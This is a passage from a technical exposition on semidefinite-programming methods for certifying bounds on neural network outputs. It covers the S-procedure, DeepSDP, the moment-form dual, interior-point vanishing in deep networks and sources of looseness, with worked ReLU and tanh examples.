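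With several quadratic constraints, an implication can be true even though no multipliers prove it. Pólik and Terlaky give the example of u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, which together imply uv ≥ 1. The points (3, −1) and (−1, 3) each violate a constraint, but their averages satisfy all four, since u and v average 1 and u² and v² average 5. If multipliers existed, the weighted-sum inequality would hold at both points and therefore for their averages, so uv would average at least 1, but it averages −3. *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure* (De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty, 2021) shows that, if some point satisfies every constraint strictly, multipliers fail to exist only when some weighted average of this kind satisfies the constraints and violates the conclusion.

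### One neuron by hand

Take a single neuron z = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1. Its largest output is 1. Two constraints are enough to prove this: 1 − x² ≥ 0, with a multiplier τ ≥ 0, and z(x − z) = 0, with a multiplier λ of either sign. For any number d,

d − z = τ(1 − x²) + λz(x − z) + r,

where r stands for the remaining terms. It is a quadratic form in (1, x, z), and its matrix has the rows

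(d − τ, 0, −1/2), (0, τ, −λ/2) and (−1/2, −λ/2, λ).

If this matrix is positive semidefinite, r is never negative, and z ≤ d for every permitted x. The block for x and z has determinant τλ − λ²/4, which is positive if λ lies between 0 and 4τ. The determinant of the whole matrix then gives the smallest d for these weights:

d = τ + 1/(4λ − λ²/τ).

| τ | λ | Bound on z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
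| 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/6 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | none |

For a fixed τ, the best choice is λ = 2τ. This leaves d = τ + 1/(4τ), which is smallest at τ = 1/2. The resulting proof is the identity

1 − z = ½(1 − x²) + z(x − z) + ½[(1 − z)² + (x − z)²].

The two squares come from the matrix with rows (½, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1). Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity for all real x and z. For pairs that the neuron produces, the first term and the squares are non-negative and the second term is zero, so z ≤ 1.

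The first two rows of the table also give valid bounds for the neuron, though weaker than z ≤ 1. As with the earlier bound on x, the optimiser affects only how tight the bound is, so we can check a certificate without trusting the optimiser.

This can also correct for rounding. Suppose a solver returns a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is −δ, slightly below zero. Then r ≥ −δ(1 + x² + z²). Each of the three terms in brackets is at most 1, so the bound d + 3δ is valid. The same correction works for larger networks, using interval arithmetic to bound the squared length of the vector.

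### Constraints on the input

A network has more constraints and multipliers of the same kinds. For a box with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i, each coordinate gives the constraint (x_i − l_i)(u_i − x_i) ≥ 0, with its own multiplier τ_i ≥ 0. Doubling the weighted sum of the left-hand sides, as for the activation constraints, gives a quadratic form in the vector (1, x) with matrix P. The corner entry of P is −2 Σ τ_i l_i u_i, the entry linking the constant to x_i is τ_i(l_i + u_i), and the diagonal entry for x_i is −2τ_i.

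If every τ_i is positive, the set where the weighted sum is non-negative is an ellipsoid through all the corners of the box. For the square with −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1, equal multipliers give a circle of radius √2. Raising τ₁ relative to τ₂ makes the ellipse narrower in the x₁ direction and longer in the x₂ direction. By adjusting the multipliers, the program can fit the ellipsoid to the output being bounded.

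A polytope consists of the points that satisfy m linear inequalities H_i x ≤ h_i. DeepSDP multiplies these inequalities in pairs:

(h_i − H_i x)(h_j − H_j x) ≥ 0 for i ≠ j.

The pairwise products of the constraints describe a triangle exactly, because a point outside the triangle lies beyond one or two sides, never all three, and so makes at least one product negative. For an unbounded region, the products can also admit points outside the region. For example, the quadrant x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 gives only the product x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which also holds when both coordinates are negative.

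A polytope with m faces has m(m − 1)/2 pairwise products. If two bounding planes meet outside the polytope, their product describes the polytope only loosely, and Fazlyab and colleagues suggest leaving it out. A box with n_x coordinates has 2n_x faces and therefore 2n_x² − n_x products. The n_x products of opposite faces describe the box exactly, and Fazlyab and colleagues found that adding the others did not tighten the bounds they computed.

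An ellipsoid needs only one constraint, 1 − ‖Ax + b‖² ≥ 0, and one multiplier. A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, so merging that map into the network's first layer leaves the cube, which is a box, as the input set.

### Stacking the layers

The activation constraints involve pre-activations y and post-activations z from every layer. Each pre-activation is an affine function of the previous layer's output, so DeepSDP does not need separate variables for the pre-activations. It uses one stacked vector w containing the constant 1, the input x and all the post-activations. For a network with two hidden layers, w = (1, x, z⁽¹⁾, z⁽²⁾), where superscripts denote layers. The matrix E below converts w into the vector (1, y, z) used with the activation matrix Q. Each row of the table computes one part of that vector.

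| | 1 | x | z⁽¹⁾ | z⁽²⁾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **y⁽¹⁾** | b₁ | W₁ | 0 | 0 |
| **y⁽²⁾** | b₂ | 0 | W₂ | 0 |
| **z⁽¹⁾** | 0 | 0 | I | 0 |
| **z⁽²⁾** | 0 | 0 | 0 | I |

W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are the bias vectors, and I is the identity matrix. The activation constraints then become

M_mid(Q) = EᵀQE,

since w·(EᵀQE)w = (Ew)·Q(Ew), which is non-negative whenever w comes from a real run of the network. A simpler matrix picks out (1, x) and turns P into M_in(P) in the same way.

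Because Q covers all neurons at once, it can include repeated-activation constraints between layers. To include them, Fazlyab and colleagues assume that every layer has the same activation function. Khalife and colleagues instead build the activation part by extracting the triple (1, y, z) for each neuron and adding up the weighted constraints, so different neurons can have different activation functions.

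### The output and the complete inequality

To prove c·f(x) ≤ d, DeepSDP uses a matrix S for the vector (1, f(x)). Its rows are (−2d, cᵀ) and (c, 0), so its quadratic form equals 2(c·f(x) − d). The output is an affine function of the last hidden layer, and substituting this function gives a matrix M_out(S) that acts on w. The complete condition is

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix is negative semidefinite.

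For the single neuron, y equals x, the stacked vector is (1, x, z) and the three matrices are small enough to write out:

| Matrix | Row for 1 | Row for x | Row for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_in | (2τ, 0, 0) | (0, −2τ, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| M_mid | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, λ) | (0, λ, −2λ) |
| M_out | (−2d, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (2τ − 2d, 0, 1) | (0, −2τ, λ) | (1, λ, −2λ) |

The sum is −2 times the matrix of the remainder r, so it is negative semidefinite exactly when r is never negative.

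The proof of soundness takes a few lines. Suppose the condition holds, and choose any x in the perturbation set. Run the network on x and collect the results in w. Multiplying the matrix inequality by w on both sides gives

w·M_in(P)w + w·M_mid(Q)w + 2(c·f(x) − d) ≤ 0.

The first term is non-negative because x lies in the perturbation set, and the second is non-negative because w contains the activation function's true values. The third term therefore cannot be positive, so c·f(x) ≤ d. The argument holds for any number of layers, however P and Q were found.

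### Data, unknowns and the smallest bound

The data of the semidefinite program are the network's weights and biases, the perturbation set, the output direction c, and the pre-activation ranges, which interval arithmetic computes in advance. The unknowns are the multipliers in P and Q. The network's inputs and activations are neither data nor unknowns, because the matrix inequality covers all their possible values at once. Every entry of the matrix is linear in the multipliers because the weights that multiply them are fixed.

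The number d can play either role. If a safety rule prescribes a limit, d is part of the data, and the question is whether any multipliers satisfy the LMI. Otherwise d is an unknown too. It enters the matrix linearly, so minimising it is a semidefinite program:

minimise d over P, Q and d, subject to M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0 and the sign conditions on the multipliers.

For the running example with two inputs and two neurons, the stacked vector is (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂), and the smallest bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.414. With coefficients rounded to three decimals, the proof is

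2.414 − (z₁ + z₂) = 0.854(1 − x₁²) + 0.354(1 − x₂²)
+ 0.707[z₁(x₁ + x₂ − z₁) + z₂(x₁ − x₂ − z₂)]
+ 0.207(z₁ + z₂ − 2.414)² + 0.854(x₁ − 0.414(z₁ + z₂))² + 0.354(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)².

The first line contains the input constraints, the second the activation constraints and the third the remainder, written as three squares. At the worst-case input (1, 1), the true post-activations are 2 and 0. The first two lines are zero there, and the squares add up to 0.414, which is the gap between the certified bound and the true maximum of 2.

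For deep networks, a solver may fail to find the best multipliers. Interior-point solvers work reliably if the program and its dual both have strictly feasible points. For the dual, this means a feasible matrix that is positive definite, not just semidefinite. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested for such matrices using ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on images of handwritten digits. Their high-precision solver completed the test on 98% of the instances with eight layers, 18% with ten and none with sixteen. In the ten-layer instances it completed, the margin of positive definiteness was zero up to numerical error. Without a strictly feasible dual matrix, an optimal set of multipliers may not exist, and solvers can return wrong values. A sound but possibly loose bound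 is still available by checking the returned multipliers and correcting d for any negative eigenvalue.

### Counting the multipliers

Each ReLU neuron has three multipliers, λ_i, ν_i and η_i. Repeated-activation constraints add one more for every pair of neurons. The table lists the counts for n neurons, n_x inputs and n_y outputs.

| Part of the program | Number of unknowns |
|---|---|
| Box as input set | n_x |
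| Polytope with m faces as input set | m(m − 1)/2 |
| Ellipsoid as input set | 1 |
| ReLU constraints on single neurons | 3n |
| Repeated-activation constraints, all pairs | n(n − 1)/2 |
| Bound in one output direction | 1 |
| Ellipsoid around the output | n_y(n_y + 3)/2 |

One network that Fazlyab and colleagues tested has two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. With a box as the input set and a bound in one direction, the program has 1,203 unknowns without repeated-activation constraints, 61,203 with constraints only on pairs of neurons in different layers, and 81,003 with constraints on all pairs. The matrix has 403 rows and columns in each case, because the constraints change its entries but not its size. Other activation functions can need more multipliers per neuron. For example, the fitted description of tanh needs nine.

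### Polytopes around the output

Each program bounds the output in one direction. Bounds in several directions c₁, c₂, … together enclose all possible outputs in a polytope. An interval for a single output takes two programs, one for the upper end and one for the lower. The multipliers may differ between directions because each program optimizes them for its own face of the polytope.

Fazlyab and colleagues used such a polytope to check a controller. Their controlled system has two state variables, each of which must stay between −5 and 5, and a control signal that must stay between −1 and 1. They trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step. The network's raw output u can exceed the permitted range, but two additional ReLU layers can clip it exactly:

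1 − max(0, 2 − max(0, u + 1)).

For u = 5 this gives 1, for u = −3 it gives −1, and for u = 0.5 it gives 0.5. The clipped controller is therefore also a ReLU network, so DeepSDP can analyse it. The next state depends on the current state and the network's output, so their matrix S includes both x and f(x). They looked for a box of states that the system never leaves once inside. To verify a candidate box, they bounded the next state in several directions and checked that the resulting polytope lay inside the box. In the largest box they could verify, both state variables lie between −0.65 and 0.65.

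Verifying a classifier takes one program for each wrong class, so a dataset with 1,000 classes requires 999 programs for each image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) replace these with a single program in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*. They add a variable β_j for each wrong class, which equals 1 for the class with the largest margin and 0 for the others. The largest margin is then Σ β_j f_j(x) minus the score of the right class. This expression is quadratic in β and the last hidden layer, so it fits into a semidefinite program if the stacked vector also contains β. The conditions β_j² = β_j and Σ β_j = 1 are quadratic and linear constraints. The matrix grows by one row and column for each wrong class, but Boyer and colleagues first remove every class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another wrong class. They also add inequalities for the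 products of β with the activations to tighten the relaxation.

### Ellipsoids around the output

A single program can also enclose the output in an ellipsoid by requiring ‖Af(x) + b‖ ≤ 1. The symmetric matrix A and the vector b are unknowns, and the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to 1/det A. Squaring the condition produces nonlinear terms such as A², so the matrix inequality is no longer an LMI.

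Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, restore linearity with a Schur complement, which replaces a squared term with extra rows and columns. In the scalar case, s + g² ≤ 0 holds exactly when the matrix with rows (s, g) and (g, −1) is negative semidefinite, and this matrix is linear in g. Applying the same step to Af(x) + b turns the condition into an LMI in A, b and the multipliers. Minimising −log det A subject to this LMI gives the smallest ellipsoid that the constraints can certify. The objective is nonlinear but convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

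This construction can also handle random inputs that have no fixed limits. The first step is to choose an ellipsoid that contains the input with a probability of, say, at least 95%. If a second ellipsoid contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first, it contains the random output with at least the same probability. The size of the first ellipsoid depends on how much is known about the input. For two normally distributed inputs, the limit on the squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance, is 5.99. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of 40, so the ellipsoid has to be about 2.6 times as wide.

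### When no multipliers exist

If the LMI has a solution for a given d, the output never exceeds d. The converse is false. In the running example, the output is at most 2, but the LMI has no solution for d = 2.2.

The averaging argument from the S-procedure shows why. Suppose the stacked vector takes two assignments of values, one with x = (1, 1) and z = (1.707, 0.707), and the other with x = (1, −1) and z = (0.707, 1.707). Both inputs are permitted, but the network does not produce these post-activations. At (1, 1), for example, it produces 2 and 0. On average, however, the two assignments satisfy every constraint. Both input constraints are zero. For each neuron, z(y − z) is 0.5 in one assignment and −0.5 in the other, so it averages to zero. The average post-activation is 1.207, which exceeds both zero and the average pre-activation of 1. The repeated-activation constraint also holds,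 with a value of 1 in both assignments. The average output is 2.414, so no weighted sum of these constraints can prove a smaller bound.

The Stanford lecture slides *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) give the general form of such a certificate, a positive semidefinite matrix Z that is incompatible with every choice of multipliers. In the running example, averaging the matrix wwᵀ over the two assignments gives a suitable Z. This Z proves that the LMI has no solution for d = 2.2, but it does not provide a counterexample, because no input has an output above 2.2. A verifier that reaches this point has to report the property as undecided.

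## The dual problem: a matrix of products of activations

Averaging two assignments of values to the inputs and activations gave a matrix Z that rules out d = 2.2 in the running example. Searching all matrices of this kind for the one with the largest output is also a semidefinite program, known as the moment form. Raghunathan and colleagues derived it in 2018 directly from the equations of a ReLU network. The multiplier form is its dual, and each multiplier corresponds to one constraint on Z.

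### From products to a matrix

Take a network with one hidden layer, pre-activations y = Wx + b and output c·z. The exact description of the ReLU turns verification into a problem with quadratic constraints:

maximise c·z subject to
z_i ≥ 0, z_i ≥ y_i and z_i² = y_i z_i for every neuron,
x_j² ≤ (l_j + u_j)x_j − l_j u_j for every input.

The last line is (x_j − l_j)(u_j − x_j) ≥ 0, multiplied out. The maximum is f*, so this problem is as hard as the original. The difficulty comes from the squares and products.

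Let w = (1, x, z) and let Z = wwᵀ, the matrix of all pairwise products of the entries of w. For one input and one neuron, its rows are (1, x, z), (x, x², xz) and (z, xz, z²). Z[x] denotes the entry for x, Z[xz] the entry for xz, and so on. Each constraint is then linear in the entries of Z. The pre-activations don't need separate entries, since Z[y_i] is short for b_i + Σ_j W_ij Z[x_j], and Z[y_i z_i] is short for b_i Z[z_i] + Σ_j W_ij Z[x_j z_i].

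A symmetric matrix has the form wwᵀ, with 1 as the first entry of w, exactly when its corner entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite and it has rank one. Rank one means that all rows are multiples of a single row. This is the only non-convex condition, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and keep the rest:

maximise Σ c_i Z[z_i] subject to
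Z[z_i] ≥ 0, Z[z_i] ≥ Z[y_i] and Z[z_i z_i] = Z[y_i z_i] for every neuron,
Z[x_j x_j] ≤ (l_j + u_j)Z[x_j] − l_j u_j for every input,
Z[1] = 1 and Z ⪰ 0.

Every real run of the network still gives a permitted Z, so the maximum is at least f*. In the running example the best matrix is the average from the previous section:

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
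| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **z₁** | 1.207 | 1.207 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| **z₂** | 1.207 | 1.207 | −0.5 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

The first row of Z gives x₂ the value 0, but the diagonal gives x₂² the value 1. No single number satisfies both, but they are the averages of x₂ and x₂² when x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The first row also contains the input (1, 0), which the constraints guarantee is in the box. The network outputs 2 on this input, so f* lies between 2 and 2.414. If the optimal Z has rank one, its first row contains the values from an actual run of the network, and the bound is exact.

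For a network with L hidden layers, w contains the activations of every layer. With z⁽⁰⁾ = x, the program becomes

maximise c·Z[z⁽ᴸ⁾] subject to, for every layer k from 1 to L,
Z[z⁽ᵏ⁾] ≥ 0 and Z[z⁽ᵏ⁾] ≥ W_k Z[z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾] + b_k,
Z[zz] = Z[yz] for each neuron in layer k,
Z[zz] ≤ (l + u)Z[z] − lu for each entry of z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾,
and Z[1] = 1, Z ⪰ 0.

The fourth line limits the inputs and the hidden activations, whose ranges l to u come from interval arithmetic. The limits on hidden activations are redundant in the exact problem, since the network's actual activations never leave these ranges, but they can lower the bound in the relaxed problem.

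### Vectors in place of numbers

Because Z is positive semidefinite, it can be factored as VVᵀ, so each entry of Z is the dot product of two rows of V. The relaxation therefore replaces every number with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector **e**, an input becomes **x**, and an activation becomes **z**. The value of a neuron is **z**·**e**, the component of **z** along **e**, and the value of its square is |**z**|². A vector can be longer than its component along **e**, so the relaxation can give x₂ the value 0 and x₂² the value 1.

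The input constraint keeps **x** inside a ball with centre ½(l + u)**e** and radius ½(u − l). The ReLU equality becomes **z**·(**z** − **y**) = 0, so **z** is perpendicular to **z** − **y**. By Thales' theorem, **z** then lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **y**. This sphere has centre ½**y** and radius ½|**y**|, so

**z**·**e** ≤ ½(**y**·**e** + |**y**|).

The ReLU satisfies max(0, y) = ½(y + |y|). The relaxation uses the same formula but replaces the absolute value with the length of the vector **y**. It matches the ReLU when **y** is parallel to **e**, and the bound gets looser as **y** turns away from **e**.

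This gives the bound for the running example by hand. Adding the inequalities for **y**₁ = **x**₁ + **x**₂ and **y**₂ = **x**₁ − **x**₂ shows that the output is at most

**x**₁·**e** + ½(|**x**₁ + **x**₂| + |**x**₁ − **x**₂|).

The two lengths are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides **x**₁ and **x**₂. Both sides have length at most 1, so the squares of the diagonals add up to at most 4, and the diagonals add up to at most 2√2. They reach this bound when the parallelogram is a square, with **x**₁ = **e** and **x**₂ perpendicular to it, which gives an output of 1 + √2. For real numbers the parallelogram is flat, so its diagonals add up to at most 2 and the output is at most 2.

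For a single neuron with input x between l and u, the relaxation allows outputs up to ½(x + √((l + u)x − lu)). This curve passes through both ends of the ReLU's graph and is never below the upper line of the triangle relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, it allows 0.87 at x = 0, while the triangle allows 0.75. The semidefinite program gains its advantage when several neurons depend on the same inputs, because those neurons then share the vectors **x**₁, **x**₂ and so on.

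In a deep network, the vectors **z** of one layer are the inputs of the next, so long vectors loosen every later bound. The limits on hidden activations counteract this by requiring |**z**|² ≤ u(**z**·**e**) when z lies between 0 and u.

### Deriving the multipliers

Give each constraint of the moment form a multiplier, with the same letters as in the multiplier form. For any permitted Z and any non-negative τ, ν and η,

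Σ c_i Z[z_i] ≤ Σ c_i Z[z_i]
+ Σ τ_j((l_j + u_j)Z[x_j] − l_j u_j − Z[x_j x_j])
+ Σ λ_i(Z[y_i z_i] − Z[z_i z_i])
+ Σ ν_i(Z[z_i] − Z[y_i]) + Σ η_i Z[z_i],

because every added term is zero or positive. The right-hand side is linear in Z. Since Z[1] = 1, one can write it as d − ⟨R, Z⟩ for any number d, where ⟨R, Z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and R is the matrix of the quadratic form

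r = d − c·z − Σ τ_j(x_j − l_j)(u_j − x_j) − Σ λ_i z_i(y_i − z_i) − Σ ν_i(z_i − y_i) − Σ η_i z_i.

This is the remainder from the S-procedure. If R is positive semidefinite, then ⟨R, Z⟩ is non-negative for every Z ⪰ 0, because Z is a sum of matrices vvᵀ and ⟨R, vvᵀ⟩ = v·Rv ≥ 0. The output is therefore at most d. If R is not positive semidefinite, some v has v·Rv < 0. Adding larger and larger multiples of vvᵀ to Z then makes d − ⟨R, Z⟩ arbitrarily large, so these multipliers give no upper bound over the set of all Z ⪰ 0. The best bound therefore comes from minimising d subject to R ⪰ 0. The matrix in DeepSDP's inequality is −2R, so this minimisation is the multiplier form.

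| Constraint in the moment form | Counterpart in the multiplier form | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on input j | τ_j | non-negative |
| Z[z_i] ≥ 0 | η_i | non-negative |
| Z[z_i] ≥ Z[y_i] | ν_i | non-negative |
| Z[z_i z_i] = Z[y_i z_i] | λ_i | either |
| Z[1] = 1 | the bound d | either |
| Z ⪰ 0 | the matrix R | positive semidefinite |

When Z and the multipliers are optimal and their objective values are equal, every added term is zero, and so is ⟨R, Z⟩. In the running example, the proof of the bound 2.414 ended with three squares, which are all zero at x = (1, 1), z = (1.707, 0.707) and at the second assignment that makes up Z. The multipliers ν and η are zero because both activations exceed their lower limits on average.

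### Which constraints have to match

The two forms have the same value only if the constraints on Z and the multipliers match one to one. This match must cover the input set, the single-neuron ReLU constraints, the links between neurons, the limits on hidden activations and the treatment of stable neurons.

The 2018 program and DeepSDP use the same constraints for a box and for an unstable ReLU. Only DeepSDP adds repeated-activation constraints and turns inequalities into equalities for stable neurons, and only the 2018 program includes the limits on hidden activations. Fazlyab and colleagues compared the two on random networks with ten inputs, averaging the bounds over 100 networks for each depth. With one hidden layer, the average was 1.12 for DeepSDP and 1.13 for the 2018 program. With five layers, it was 218.8 for DeepSDP and 266.3 for the 2018 program.

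Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, rewrote both programs in terms of z and s = z − y to show what each leaves out. The 2018 program places no sign condition on products of different neurons' values. The 2022 version of DeepSDP requires every product z_i s_j to be non-negative. This is slightly stronger than the original DeepSDP, which constrains only the sum of two such products for each pair of neurons.

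### The evidence of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow with the size of the network. In one example, a network has n_x inputs between −1 and 1 and a hidden layer of n neurons whose weights are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its output is the sum of all activations. Each pre-activation can range from −n_x to n_x, so at x = 0 the triangle allows every activation to equal n_x/2. The triangle bound is therefore at least n·n_x/2.

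The vectors give a smaller bound for the semidefinite program. By the ReLU equality, Σ|**z**_i|² = Σ **z**_i·**y**_i, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ|**z**_i|² ≤ Σ|**y**_i|². The right-hand side is at most ‖W‖² n_x, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds the output by √n · √n_x · ‖W‖. When the entries of W are random signs, ‖W‖ is very likely at most a constant times √n + √n_x, so the bound grows no faster than n√n_x + n_x√n.

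With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, ‖W‖ is about 20, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 2,000, while the triangle bound is at least 5,000. Setting each input to the sign of the sum of its weights gives about 800, so the true maximum is at least that large. The true maximum grows at the same rate as the semidefinite bound, so their ratio stays bounded as these networks get larger.

The experiments used three networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, one trained to keep a bound on its gradient small and the other to keep a linear-programming bound small. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on attacked images. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. The first row instead gives the share that the network misclassified,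 with or without an attack.

| | Trained on gradient bound | Trained on linear program | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified under attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Triangle relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The triangle relaxation was nearly as good as the semidefinite program on the network trained for it and almost useless on the other two. The relaxation is exact for neurons that never switch between active and inactive. For a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons switched in the network trained on the linear program, compared with 75% in the one trained on the gradient bound. In the three-layer network, both relaxations used ranges computed with interval arithmetic, and tighter ranges might have helped both.

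On the network trained on attacks, the semidefinite program left 9% of the images undecided, neither certified nor misclassified. Some of these may have been vulnerable to a stronger attack. On images the program could not certify, the correct class led by 1.2 on average after the attack, compared with 4.5 on certified images.

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about five. For the three-layer network, Z has 1,135 rows and 644,680 distinct entries. Mixed-integer programming left 30% of images uncertified on the gradient-trained network, more than the semidefinite program did. But it also handled convolutional networks, which were too large for the semidefinite program, and left only 4.4% and 7.2% of images uncertified on two of them. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that the cubic complexity of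 semidefinite verifiers still restricts them to small models.

### Why duality needs strict feasibility

The derivation does not show that an optimal set of multipliers exists. Strict feasibility (Slater's condition) would normally guarantee this, and for the moment form it requires a positive definite Z.

Suppose a neuron is inactive and bound propagation has found the range 0 to 0 for z, so the constraint on its range is −z² ≥ 0. In the moment form this forces Z[zz] = 0. A zero on the diagonal of a positive semidefinite matrix makes its whole row and column zero, as *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations* (2026) illustrates with a two-by-two matrix. This gives the correct maximum, z = 0, but it also means that no permitted Z is positive definite.

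As in the earlier S-procedure example with −x² ≥ 0, no finite multiplier proves the exact bound, which here is z ≤ 0. A multiplier κ proves only z ≤ 1/(4κ), so a solver searching for the best κ keeps increasing it until rounding errors dominate.

The optimal values of the two forms still agree for ReLU networks with a bounded input set, because strict feasibility of either form is enough and the multiplier form is always strictly feasible. A strictly feasible point can be found by choosing positive τ and λ that shrink fast enough from layer to layer for the squares in r to outweigh the products, and then choosing a large d. In a deep network, however, optimal multipliers may not exist, which can make the solver unreliable. Extra constraints can instead make the multipliers non-unique. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, found that this happened when they required products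 to be non-negative, so they had to search among the multipliers for a valid certificate.

### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

Ueda and colleagues call the loss of strict feasibility in deep networks interior-point vanishing. They test for it by finding the permitted Z whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible. On the small digit networks described earlier, this eigenvalue averaged 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers, 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ with four, 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ with six and 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers the computed average was −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the true value cannot be negative, so this is numerical error. Continuing the earlier trend would give about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is smaller than the error, so the experiment cannot distinguish a complete loss of strict feasibility from a margin too small to compute. A solver with ordinary precision would have difficulty in either case.

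Ueda and colleagues propose two causes. The first is inactive neurons, as in the example above. The team removed every neuron with an upper limit of zero before the test, but bound propagation misses some inactive neurons. Their proof does not cover the missed neurons, because these have positive upper limits in the program.

The second cause is small weights. The smallest eigenvalue of Z cannot exceed any diagonal entry, and they show that a neuron's diagonal entry is at most

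(1 + T)(b_i² + Σ_j W_ij²),

where T limits the sum of squared activations in the previous layer. A single neuron with a small bias and small weights can therefore keep the eigenvalue close to zero. This does not explain the effect of depth, because T usually grows from layer to layer.

They also tested four networks from earlier verification research, each with 100 neurons per layer, on one instance each. The nine-layer network gave −1.8 × 10⁻⁴, again a numerical error. The three two-layer networks gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ and −1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Ueda and colleagues count all four as cases of vanishing, but the two positive values are above the average for their own two-layer networks, on which the solver had few problems.

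They then tried five remedies on digit networks with 20 neurons per layer and full-size images. They used 50 instances at each depth and counted a solver as successful if the values of the two forms differed by less than 10⁻⁶. LayerSDP is a later version of the 2018 program that adds the triangle's upper line.

| Layers | 2018 program | LayerSDP | Tolerance in the ReLU equality | No limits on hidden activations |
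|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The tolerance lets Z[zz] and Z[yz] differ by up to 0.01. In the multiplier form, this adds 0.01 Σ|λ_i| to the bound, which discourages very large multipliers but noticeably loosens the bound. Removing the limits on hidden activations sets their multipliers to zero. Both changes enlarge the set of permitted matrices, so the bounds remain valid. The other three remedies, a relaxation based on a leaky ReLU and two ways of rescaling the program, solved at most 8% of the ten-layer instances and none of the deeper ones.

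Removing the limits loosened the bounds only slightly, and Ueda and colleagues conclude that the limits do more harm than good. Raghunathan and colleagues had found the opposite in 2018, when more than 90% of images went uncertified without the limits. The 2025 comparison averaged the change in the bound on narrow networks, using only instances that every method solved, which excludes the deepest ones, whereas the 2018 experiment counted certified images on wider networks. A user can run the program with and without the limits and keep the smaller valid bound.

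A more general remedy is facial reduction, which replaces the program with an equivalent smaller one that has a positive definite solution. Deleting the row and column of an inactive neuron is a simple case. In general, finding what to delete requires solving further semidefinite programs, which may also be unstable. Ueda and colleagues did not try this. *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) points out that strict feasibility alone does not guarantee stability, so even successful facial reduction would not solve every numerical problem.

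## Where the bound becomes loose

The gap between a certified bound and the true maximum has two parts. Let g be the largest output at any single assignment of numbers to the inputs and activations that satisfies every constraint in the program. Then f* ≤ g ≤ d, and

d − f* = (g − f*) + (d − g).

The part g − f* is positive when the constraints allow values that the network cannot produce and that give a larger output. Only tighter constraints can remove it. The part d − g is the loss in the S-procedure. The constraints imply that the output never exceeds g, but no weighted sum of them proves a bound below d. For a ReLU network, the constraints describe every neuron exactly, so g = f* and the whole gap is loss in the S-procedure.

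This loss depends on which constraints the program includes. Adding an inequality that the others already imply doesn't rule out any more single assignments, but it can rule out averages of assignments and so lower the bound. The loss therefore grows when the program leaves out relations between neurons or uses loose ranges for hidden neurons. It can also accumulate from layer to layer.

### Constraints looser than the activation function

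Suppose we want to bound 2z − x for a tanh neuron z = tanh(x), with x between −1 and 1. Such combinations of input and activation occur in control problems, where the next state depends on both. The true maximum of 2z − x is about 0.533, at x = 0.881.

If we describe the neuron with the sector z(x − z) ≥ 0 and its exact output range, −0.762 to 0.762, the pair x = z = 0.762 satisfies both constraints and gives 2z − x = 0.762, so no choice of multipliers can prove a bound below 0.762. The local sector for this range, with slopes 0.762 and 1, also allows this pair, which lies on the line z = x. A shifted sector whose lines cross at (0.881, 0.707) excludes it.

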